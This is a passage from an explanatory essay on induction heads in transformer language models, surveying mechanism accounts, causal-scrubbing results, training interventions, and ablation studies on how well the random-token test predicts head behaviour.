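Aʰ⁻¹ ⊗ Aʰ⁻² ⊗ W′

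in which the first factor moves information one position forward on the query side and the second moves it two positions forward on the key side. Together with the usual term, this gives the score

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁ + tᵢ₋₁ᵀ W′ tⱼ₋₂

Suppose every match adds 3 to the score. Position 3 scores 6 because both tokens match, and position 6 scores 3 because only "red" matches. The other six positions score zero. After softmax, "tin" gets about 94 per cent of the attention and "fox" about 5 per cent. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position with two matches gets far more than twice the attention of a position with one.

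This head uses both Q-composition and K-composition, and it needs information about the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues saw two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably to supply it. The head still finds its target by comparing tokens with shifted keys, so we can reasonably call it an extension of the 2021 mechanism. Pointer arithmetic is harder to describe that way because it leaves the keys unshifted and compares positions instead.

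### How much the simple account explains

The simple two-head account should be most likely to hold in two-layer attention-only models. Even there, replacing an induction head's attention with idealised matching left about a quarter of its effect unexplained in Adam Scherlis's replication, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. That matching included matches of two tokens.

Scherlis's inspection of the weights was more favourable, as the wiring mostly matched the 2021 paper's description. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copied its information into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translated it back for comparison with the current token.

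The original account looked simple partly because of a bug in how Elhage and colleagues measured composition. The bug, which they later corrected, made the measure respond strongly to the kind of composition an induction head needs and filter out other kinds.

Replacing a head's attention with an ideal pattern tests where the head attends, but not what information determines where it attends. Researchers at Redwood developed causal scrubbing to test claims about that information. Any account of a mechanism implies that some information doesn't affect it. They replace that information with what the model computes on a different, randomly chosen text. If the account is right, the model's predictions should get no worse.

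The Redwood researchers applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer, two of which they identified as induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The model's normal loss on these was 0.160. When the induction heads received an unrelated text and the rest of the model received the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what the induction heads contribute, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of it survived:

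recovered loss = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

In the simple account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copied from the preceding token, and its value (the information it passes on) only on the token it attends to. The researchers scrubbed each part separately, then all three together, and revised the account several times. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered.

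| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add the average attention of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
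| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The revisions add behaviour of first-layer heads that the simple account leaves out. Many of these heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way before the second layer reads it. An induction head reads this altered vector, so its weights probably allow for the change. Three first-layer heads attend to the current token and all its earlier copies, such as every earlier "Democratic" when the current token is "Democratic". First-layer heads read only the tokens themselves, so the output of these three is much the same as if they attended to the current token alone.

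These three heads do what the first step of pointer arithmetic requires. But in this model, what heads copy doesn't include positional information, so they cannot pass on a token's position. The induction heads use the three heads' output for something else.

The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. The model's tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I’ve" into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". When the preceding token is "a", the head often attends two positions back.

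### What a recovered loss of 35 per cent means

The Redwood researchers concluded that the simple account was badly wrong about these heads. A defender of the account can reply that it gets the main idea right and leaves out details. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which reading is correct.

One is that errors in the three parts compound. For the simple account, the product of the separate results is

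0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36

which is almost exactly the combined result of 35 per cent. The product comes within two percentage points of the combined result in every row of the table. An account that recovered 90 per cent on each part would therefore be expected to recover only about 73 per cent overall. A result of 35 per cent doesn't mean that two-thirds of the mechanism is missing.

The result also depends on the method of replacement. Scrubbing replaces information with information from another text rather than just removing it, and a query formed partly from the wrong text can direct the head to the wrong position. The largest single improvement, from 35 to 62 per cent, came from allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads. Much of what the simple account missed may therefore concern how the model represents tokens by the time the induction head reads them. Those representations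 are part of the mechanism, but they don't contradict the claim that the head matches the current token against preceding ones.

A high percentage of recovered loss can be misleading too, because a hypothesis that every part of the model matters would recover all of it without explaining anything. The version that recovered 91 per cent did so partly because it left four first-layer heads alone, and the researchers preferred more specific claims that recovered slightly less. The measure can also go below zero or above 100 per cent, so it isn't a true fraction.

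The result did not surprise either side. The Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of the 2022 paper's authors, who guessed the recovered loss roughly correctly. The two sides disagree mainly about how complete a description must be to explain the heads. The 79 per cent figure for keys is probably the most relevant to the question of kinds, because it means that information about the preceding token, copied by a single head, accounts for most of what the keys contribute. However, this result comes from one model and a selection of tokens favourable to induction.

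### Copying any token through a narrow channel

The simple account also assumes that a head can copy any token. This is difficult in a small model, where a head may have only 32 dimensions to carry one of tens of thousands of tokens. The vector at position 2 also has to hold both "red" and a record of "cup" in a way that keeps them distinguishable.

One interpretability researcher worked out two ways the heads might manage this. The first relies on compression: the model stores "cup" in dimensions that "red" doesn't use, and the induction head passes on a rough copy of "red". The second relies on subtraction. The previous-token head subtracts "cup" at position 2, and the induction head copies the difference to position 7, where the vector for "cup" is already present:

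(red − cup) + cup = red

To test these ideas, the researcher gave a two-layer attention-only model random sequences of the form … A B … A, and compared its predictions with those for the same tokens in shuffled order. The strength of induction was

S = log-odds of B in the original order − log-odds of B in the shuffled order

where the log-odds of a token with probability P is log(P / (1 − P)). Induction was fairly strong for almost every token, but it varied a great deal. It varied about as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B. Under the compression explanation, B should have made more of a difference, because a rough record of A is good enough for finding a match, whereas the model needs an accurate copy of B to predict it.

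Tokens similar to B also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B itself. The effect dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour and then changed little up to the fifteenth nearest. Neither explanation predicts this. Scherlis also found that the OV circuit of his induction heads did some approximate matching of tokens with similar meanings.

A narrow channel can still allow exact copying. Even two dimensions could keep 50,000 tokens apart, as points around a circle, with each token promoting itself most, but its neighbours on the circle would get almost the same boost. We should therefore expect a compressed copy to spread somewhat to similar tokens, but the sharp drop after B suggests that something else is helping the model pick out the exact token. The experiment measured the whole model's predictions, so that help might come from outside the induction heads.

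These results show that the wiring diagram does not specify how a head stores and copies tokens, but they do not reveal a second mechanism. Two heads could fit the diagram equally well and still store or copy tokens differently.

### What happens when training discourages prefix matching

Comparing trained models can show which mechanisms they happened to learn. It is also possible to block the usual one during training and see whether the behaviour disappears. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried this by adding a penalty to the loss:

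penalty = λ · (average prefix-matching score over all heads)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They wanted to stop the model from copying repeated text, and expected that without prefix matching it would be unable to.

In their first version, they computed the score on repeated random tokens, fed to the model separately from its normal training text. The model learned to avoid the pattern on these sequences but still performed induction on natural text, matching prefixes and copying. A researcher who used only the standard test would have concluded that the model had few or no induction heads.

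In the second version, they computed the score on the training text, at positions where a pair of tokens repeated. Prefix-matching scores fell on both natural and random text, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences at both reported settings of λ. In individual attention patterns, they found heads attending one position further along than usual.

In the example sequence, such a head would attend from the second "cup" to "tin" at position 3, instead of to "red". The previous-token head plausibly explains how this could work, although Şahin and colleagues do not trace the circuit. It adds a record of "red" at position 3, so the later head can copy "red" from there. To find position 3, the later head also needs information that "cup" came two places earlier, as a head that matches longer prefixes does.

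This head would complete the induction pattern but score zero for prefix matching. It would probably also fail the copying test, because it attends to "tin" but promotes "red". The 2022 definition is therefore narrower than the behaviour it was meant to capture, since it requires the head to read the answer from one particular position. Concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word, already suggested this for words of several tokens. The penalty experiment suggests it can also be true for literal copying of random tokens.

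We don't know how common such heads are in ordinary models. Şahin and colleagues created an unusual incentive to avoid the standard pattern, and they give one example of the alternative rather than a count of the heads that use it. Still, a low score is weaker evidence against induction in a model than a high score is for it. This may be relevant to the artificial text on which Aoyama and colleagues detected no induction heads by prefix matching but some induction-like behaviour by other measures.

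Şahin and colleagues also reset any head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as normal training did. When they also reset the training algorithm's stored information about those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head. The model kept learning to copy as long as copying helped predict the text.

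A different intervention suggests why the usual mechanism is so common. Models have other reasons to learn previous-token heads, such as joining the pieces of a split word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing one of these heads and inserted it into an untrained copy of the model, where the later heads still had random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the five highest-scoring heads at the end of normal training. The increase is small, but it suggests that training starts slightly biased towards the 2021 mechanism. If so, many models could end up with that mechanism because it is the easiest to reach, even though others would work.

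Heads that match in the same way can also have opposite effects on the output. In their main experiment, Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model without counting its loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in a normally trained model. Among the ten highest-scoring heads, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the normal model. These heads find the token that an induction head would copy and suppress it, so their function is different even though they may share half of the mechanism.

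### How finely to divide mechanisms

If some heads in GPT-2 do use pointer arithmetic, induction is multiply realised, and a kind defined by its mechanism can't include every head that passes the test. How serious this is depends on how we describe the mechanism. Craver's problem, that someone has to decide when two mechanisms are the same, arises here in a concrete form:

| Description of the mechanism | What it includes | What it leaves out |
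|---|---|---|
| An earlier head supplies information that a later head uses to find the token after a match | The 2021 mechanism, longer prefixes and pointer arithmetic | One-layer models with blended keys |
| The later head compares the current token with keys that contain the preceding token | The 2021 mechanism and longer prefixes | Pointer arithmetic |
| The query, key and value contain only what the simple account specifies | Possibly no trained head | The heads that Redwood tested |

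The broadest description of the mechanism covers nearly all the heads, but it isn't very informative, because induction heads in an ordinary transformer always depend on some earlier component. The narrowest description would cover few heads or none, since even the induction heads of a two-layer model also use other information.

The middle description is the best candidate for a mechanistic kind because it lets us predict that induction heads should fail without the previous-token heads. Consistent with this, Şahin and colleagues report that removing the two strongest previous-token heads from their normally trained billion-parameter model was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Those heads have other uses, so the loss of induction may not account for the whole drop. Still, the model is far larger than the ones in which researchers first traced the mechanism, and it contains MLP layers.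 On present evidence, a kind defined by shifted keys could well include most of the heads now called induction heads, but it would exclude any that use pointer arithmetic, however high their scores.

Someone who accepts functional kinds can count induction heads with different mechanisms as one kind. Bats and birds evolved wings separately and build them differently, but knowing that something is a wing still helps predict what the animal can do and what it will lose if the wing is damaged. The experiments with penalties and resets make this a serious option for induction, because they suggest that the function is more stable than any one way of performing it. Slater would require only that stability, but Khalidi would want a cause, and the reward for copying repeated text is a good candidate.

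However, the 2022 definition doesn't pick out this functional kind either, because it excludes heads that complete the pattern from a neighbouring position. An alternative is to define an induction head by its effect, as a head whose removal makes the model worse at continuing repeated random tokens. But this would also include previous-token heads. Şahin and colleagues avoided this problem in their ablations by removing each head's output only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. This excludes the previous-token head, which acts earlier in the text. In pointer arithmetic, though, the earlier head also writes at the last position, so the same procedure would count both heads. To say which of the two is the induction head, a researcher has to know something about how they are connected.

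## Whether the random-token test predicts behaviour on ordinary text

Researchers may know how a head is wired without knowing what it does on ordinary text. The random-token test measures how a head behaves on text whose only pattern is repetition, which people hardly ever write. If induction heads are a natural kind, a high score should also help predict what a head does on other text. It does in small attention-only models, where the 2022 ablations traced almost all in-context learning on real text to high-scoring heads. The evidence from larger models is more mixed.

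### Induction as a fallback

The Redwood researcher who separated the two definitions suspected that some heads that score high on the random-token test do something more complicated on real text, and perform induction only when random tokens leave them nothing else to use. If this is right, the test finds heads that can perform induction, but not necessarily heads that usually do.

A head doesn't need a special mechanism to switch between the two. Suppose it can attend to 50 positions, and its QK circuit adds 4 to the score of the position after a match. On random tokens the other 49 positions score zero, so the position after the match gets

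e⁴ / (e⁴ + 49) ≈ 0.53

of the attention. In ordinary text, the same QK circuit might also connect a pronoun with a name it could refer to, and add 6 to the score of a different position. The position after the match then gets only

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶ + 48) ≈ 0.11

and the name gets about 0.80. This head would score above 0.5 on the test, yet it would attend mostly to names whenever the text contained a suitable one.

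### Name movers in GPT-2

The researcher's main example comes from GPT-2 small. After "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", the model should predict "Anna". A 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues traced the heads that make this kind of prediction, known as indirect object identification:

1. At the second "Ben", head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6 (5.5 and 6.9 for short) attend to the word after the first "Ben". Their output helps to signal that the name is a repeat.
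2. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "Ben".
3. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, called name movers, attend to "Anna" and copy it.

All four numbered heads are in the top 10 per cent of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying, but they have different roles. The last word, "to", appeared earlier in the sentence, followed by "the", so a head performing induction would attend to "the". The name movers do not. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do attend where the test predicts, but in this task they help later heads avoid "Ben", which nobody could have inferred from their scores.

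However, the top 10 per cent is a generous cutoff. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports prefix-matching scores of 0.93 and 0.92 for heads 5.5 and 6.9, but only 0.45 and 0.44 for the two name movers, so a cutoff of 0.5 would separate the two pairs. The example is therefore a good argument against treating every head near the top of the ranking as an induction head, but a weaker one against the test itself.

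Adler and colleagues also compared these heads on ordinary web text. For each head, they calculated the average attention that one type of token gives another, such as "was" to "October". They used these averages to predict what the head would write if it responded only to which tokens were present, regardless of their order. If z is what the head actually writes and ẑ is the prediction, the deviation is

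D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A head can deviate because it attends to unexpected places, or because the vectors it reads contain information that they have picked up from this particular text.

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by a version of this measure, averaged over many contexts. Three induction heads and five name movers were in the top twenty. Unexpected attention contributed more than the content of the vectors to the deviation of all three induction heads, and the reverse was true for all five name movers. So the difference in test scores between the two groups corresponds to a difference on ordinary text, at least for these eight heads.

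### Heads that use context but fail the test

The test misses most of the top twenty heads in the same ranking, since twelve of them have induction scores of 0.06 or less. Of those twelve, five move information about position. Adler and colleagues tentatively describe another four as moving content, including one that appeared to carry the document's topic in all eight cases with the largest deviations. They could not say what the remaining three do.

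The Redwood researcher had described similar heads when a reader asked whether some induction-like heads might not respond to random tokens at all. In then-unpublished work, researchers replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from elsewhere and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small were sensitive to this change despite having low induction scores. The researcher didn't know whether these heads were doing some form of induction or something unrelated.

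Known induction heads can also deviate little from their average on ordinary text. When Adler and colleagues repeated a 128-token passage of real text, head 5.1 deviated more sharply than any other head, but it isn't in the top twenty for ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues found that this head needs a match of two or more tokens. Such matches are less common than single-token ones, so the head may contribute little most of the time.

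The test's ability to predict sensitivity to context also changes during training. Adler and colleagues compared the scores of Pythia-160m's heads on random tokens with their deviations on ordinary text at checkpoints throughout training. The correlation was not significant at any of the first ten checkpoints. It rose to 0.71 when induction heads formed, then declined somewhat. They attribute the decline to other context-sensitive heads that developed later, which would mean the test predicts sensitivity to context better when induction heads form than in a finished model.

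### Whether most induction heads mainly perform induction

In an online discussion about how far interpretability should rely on particular kinds of text, one participant argued that the 2021 account of induction heads described them only on a limited range of text, since they also do an unknown amount of other work. A researcher who had worked on the 2021 paper moderately disagreed, and thought most of the heads were at least "primarily induction heads". The researcher had looked informally at their behaviour on many random samples of text, and admitted that this was not rigorous.

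The same researcher distinguished between describing a function badly and finding a second function. Suppose a neuron seems to detect golden retrievers but actually detects a floppy ear shape that several breeds share. The original description was wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. Similarly, finding that an induction head matches two tokens instead of one improves the description of its function but does not show that it has a second one. A participant who had cited the causal-scrubbing results against the claim later agreed that they were probably about a different question.

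This reply can also explain the translation head, if copying and translation are two cases of one general operation. It is less convincing for the name movers, which attend to a name when exact matching would select a different token. It also doesn't cover cases like the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose behaviours formed separate clusters.

The researcher who defended induction heads also gave a good reason not to trust narrow tests. In early work at Anthropic, the researcher studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and the parts of the model seemed to have clear roles. On the full range of training text, the same parts turned out to do other things, which were often their main roles. The same reason for doubt applies to the random-token test, because repeated random tokens are an equally narrow choice of text.

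"Primarily" is a claim about amounts, and nobody in the discussion had measured them. One way to do so would be to ablate a head on ordinary text and add up the increase in loss separately for tokens that complete an earlier pair:

induction share = (increase on tokens that complete a repeated pair) / (total increase)

A share of 0.9 would support the claim, and 0.1 would be strong evidence against it. The measure would miss abstract forms of induction, such as matching a word with its translation. It would also be hard to interpret if the ablation improved some predictions, because the increases and decreases would partly cancel.

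### Which earlier copy a head prefers

Heads that clearly perform induction can make different predictions. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined a group of heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. Head 7 resembled head 4 but also attended to the tokens around the target.

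Heads 1 and 6 could both get a perfect score on a test that shows each random sequence only twice, because there is only one earlier copy to attend to. But if an article mentions New York, then New Delhi, then New Orleans, a head that attends to the latest match will promote "Orleans" after the next "New", while a head that attends to the first will promote "York".

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the third repetition of the phrase, so that its word order no longer helped to predict the rest. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder experiment, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in mixed order. Head 7 at first spread its attention over all the versions, but later attended mostly to earlier copies of the current one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head adapts over the course of the text, perhaps in response to prediction errors.

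Matching longer stretches of text may be a simpler explanation for much of what Saanum and Schulz observed. A head that matches several preceding tokens will give little attention to a scrambled copy, because few of those tokens match. It also cannot attend more to an earlier copy of the current version until that version has appeared at least once. Induction heads are already known to vary in how much text they match.

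The heads were chosen because their attention resembled that of head 4, not because of their scores on random tokens. The results show that heads with broadly similar attention can differ in important details, but we don't know how similar their scores on the random-token test would be.

### Removing high-scoring heads

If the score picks out heads that matter, removing them should hurt performance more than removing other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on artificial sequences. With all their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

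*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* extends this to tasks that are less like the test. Crosbie and Shutova took the 1 or 3 per cent of heads that scored highest for prefix matching and replaced their outputs with averages from ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In one task, the prompt contained labelled examples, and the model had to classify a new sequence of letters by whether it followed a pattern such as "XHXH". In another, it had to distinguish fruit-and-animal pairs, such as "grape shark", from furniture-and-profession pairs, such as "couch soldier". A harder version had four types of pair.

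The table gives Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy, with ten examples for the first two tasks and twenty for the last. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on the first two and 25 on the last.

| Task | No heads removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Two types of word pair | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
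| Four types of word pair | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

To find out whether the top 1 per cent of heads, about ten in all, were helping by induction, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place but blocked part of their attention. In the word-pair tasks, a head processing the name of a fruit could no longer attend to what followed earlier fruits. With four types of pair, this lowered accuracy to 59.8 per cent, almost as low as when the heads were removed. This suggests that heads that match identical tokens on the test can also match categories when a task requires it.

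In InternLM2-20B, the other model studied, blocking the pattern usually did more harm than removing the heads, possibly because a head's attention weights have to add up to one. A blocked head therefore attends to other positions and may pass on misleading information, so the damage from blocking doesn't cleanly measure how much induction contributes.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much seeing ten examples improved a model's performance on ordinary language tasks. In Llama, removing the highest-scoring 1 per cent of heads reduced this gain by 63.8 per cent when the task was to recognise subjective sentences, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. When the task was to judge sentiment, removing the highest-scoring heads reduced the gain by 113 per cent, so the model was less accurate with examples than without them. When the task was to detect hate speech, however, removing high-scoring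 heads did not reduce the gain more than removing random ones. The blocking experiments covered only the artificial tasks, so we can't tell whether the heads were performing induction on ordinary language.

The heads that Crosbie and Shutova selected by induction score might have been function-vector heads, which also tend to have high induction scores. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads. Their results support using the score to find heads that help a model learn from examples, but they don't show that those heads help because they perform induction.

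### Recalling a list in order

A task closer to the original test gives a similar result. Bajaj and colleagues showed models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and left the last copy for the model to write. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the correct next one. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered this rate from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In the base version of the same model, however, the rate was slightly lower after removing 25 random heads (0.46) than after removing the top 25 (0.54).

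Bajaj and colleagues' scores are also hard to reconcile with those from other studies. They report an average induction score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with little variation. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 per cent of heads scored 0.3 or more in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. The studies used different random tokens and sequence lengths, but these differences seem unlikely to explain why a typical head would score so much higher in one than in the other. The two studies may not be ranking heads in the same way.

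In another experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. A model relying on induction should predict the word that came after it in the list. Gemma-2-9B gave that word a probability of about 7 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it only about 0.1 per cent, hardly more than it gave other words in the list. The standard test repeats the whole sequence, so heads can match many tokens at once, but here they could match only one. The difference between the models suggests that a model with high-scoring heads won't necessarily continue a repetition after a single matching word, even when the words are random.

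### Copying the last number in a calculation

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied copying in models solving school maths problems. The model writes out its working and then gives a final answer after a marker. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the final answer usually matched the last number in the working. Even wrong answers matched it more than 90 per cent of the time.

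The marker comes after the working and normally has no earlier copy for an induction head to match, even though the task looks suited to one. So we need to ask whether heads that copy on random tokens also copy when the exact induction pattern is unavailable.

Liu multiplied each head's prefix-matching and copying scores to get an induction score, then compared the top 20 heads by this score with the top 20 in a ranking related to number copying. Two unrelated lists of 20 from a model with N heads would share 400/N heads on average.

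| Model | Number of heads | Heads on both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 2 | 1.2 |

The overlap between the top induction heads and the top heads for copying numbers is well above chance in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen. Even in Gemma, 13 of the top 20 induction heads are not among the top heads for copying numbers. A high induction score makes a head more likely to be involved in copying numbers, but most of the heads that rank highly for this task are not top induction heads.

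The second list also may not identify the heads that cause the copying. For Qwen, Liu ran the model with the working in order and with it shuffled, then ranked heads by how much putting each head's output from the ordered run into the shuffled run restored the correct answer. Liu's main ablations instead choose heads by how much they attend to the answer, which can be a poor guide to their effect. In Gemma, removing head 4 in layer 14 lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, more than removing any other single head, but it was not among the five heads that attended most to the answer. In Qwen, removing the five heads that attended most to the answer did not lower accuracy. The induction test also used only digits, operators and other common maths tokens, so its scores might differ with a wider range of tokens.

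### What one head's score can tell us

Most of these studies removed heads in groups. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the head with the highest induction score, which was at least 0.87 in each of the eight small models it examined. Removing this head made two Pythia models and OPT-125M significantly worse at completing copied sequences than removing random heads did. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP layer next to the head did about as much damage as removing the head, or more.

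A high-scoring head may matter little on its own because other heads can do the same job, as Singh and colleagues found in their small models. Chen and colleagues saw signs of something similar when they changed the training data of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, where some induction heads became weaker while others became stronger. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, most heads changed in the same direction.

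If a head in an unfamiliar model scores 0.9 on the random-token test, a researcher can reasonably expect that when a long passage repeats, the head will attend to the token that came next the first time. The head is also likely to belong to a group whose removal would make the model worse at copying or learning from examples. The researcher can't tell from the score whether removing that head alone would matter, whether it mainly performs induction on ordinary text, or which of several earlier copies it would attend to most. A head that scores 0.45 may not be an induction head at all, since GPT-2's name movers score about the same.
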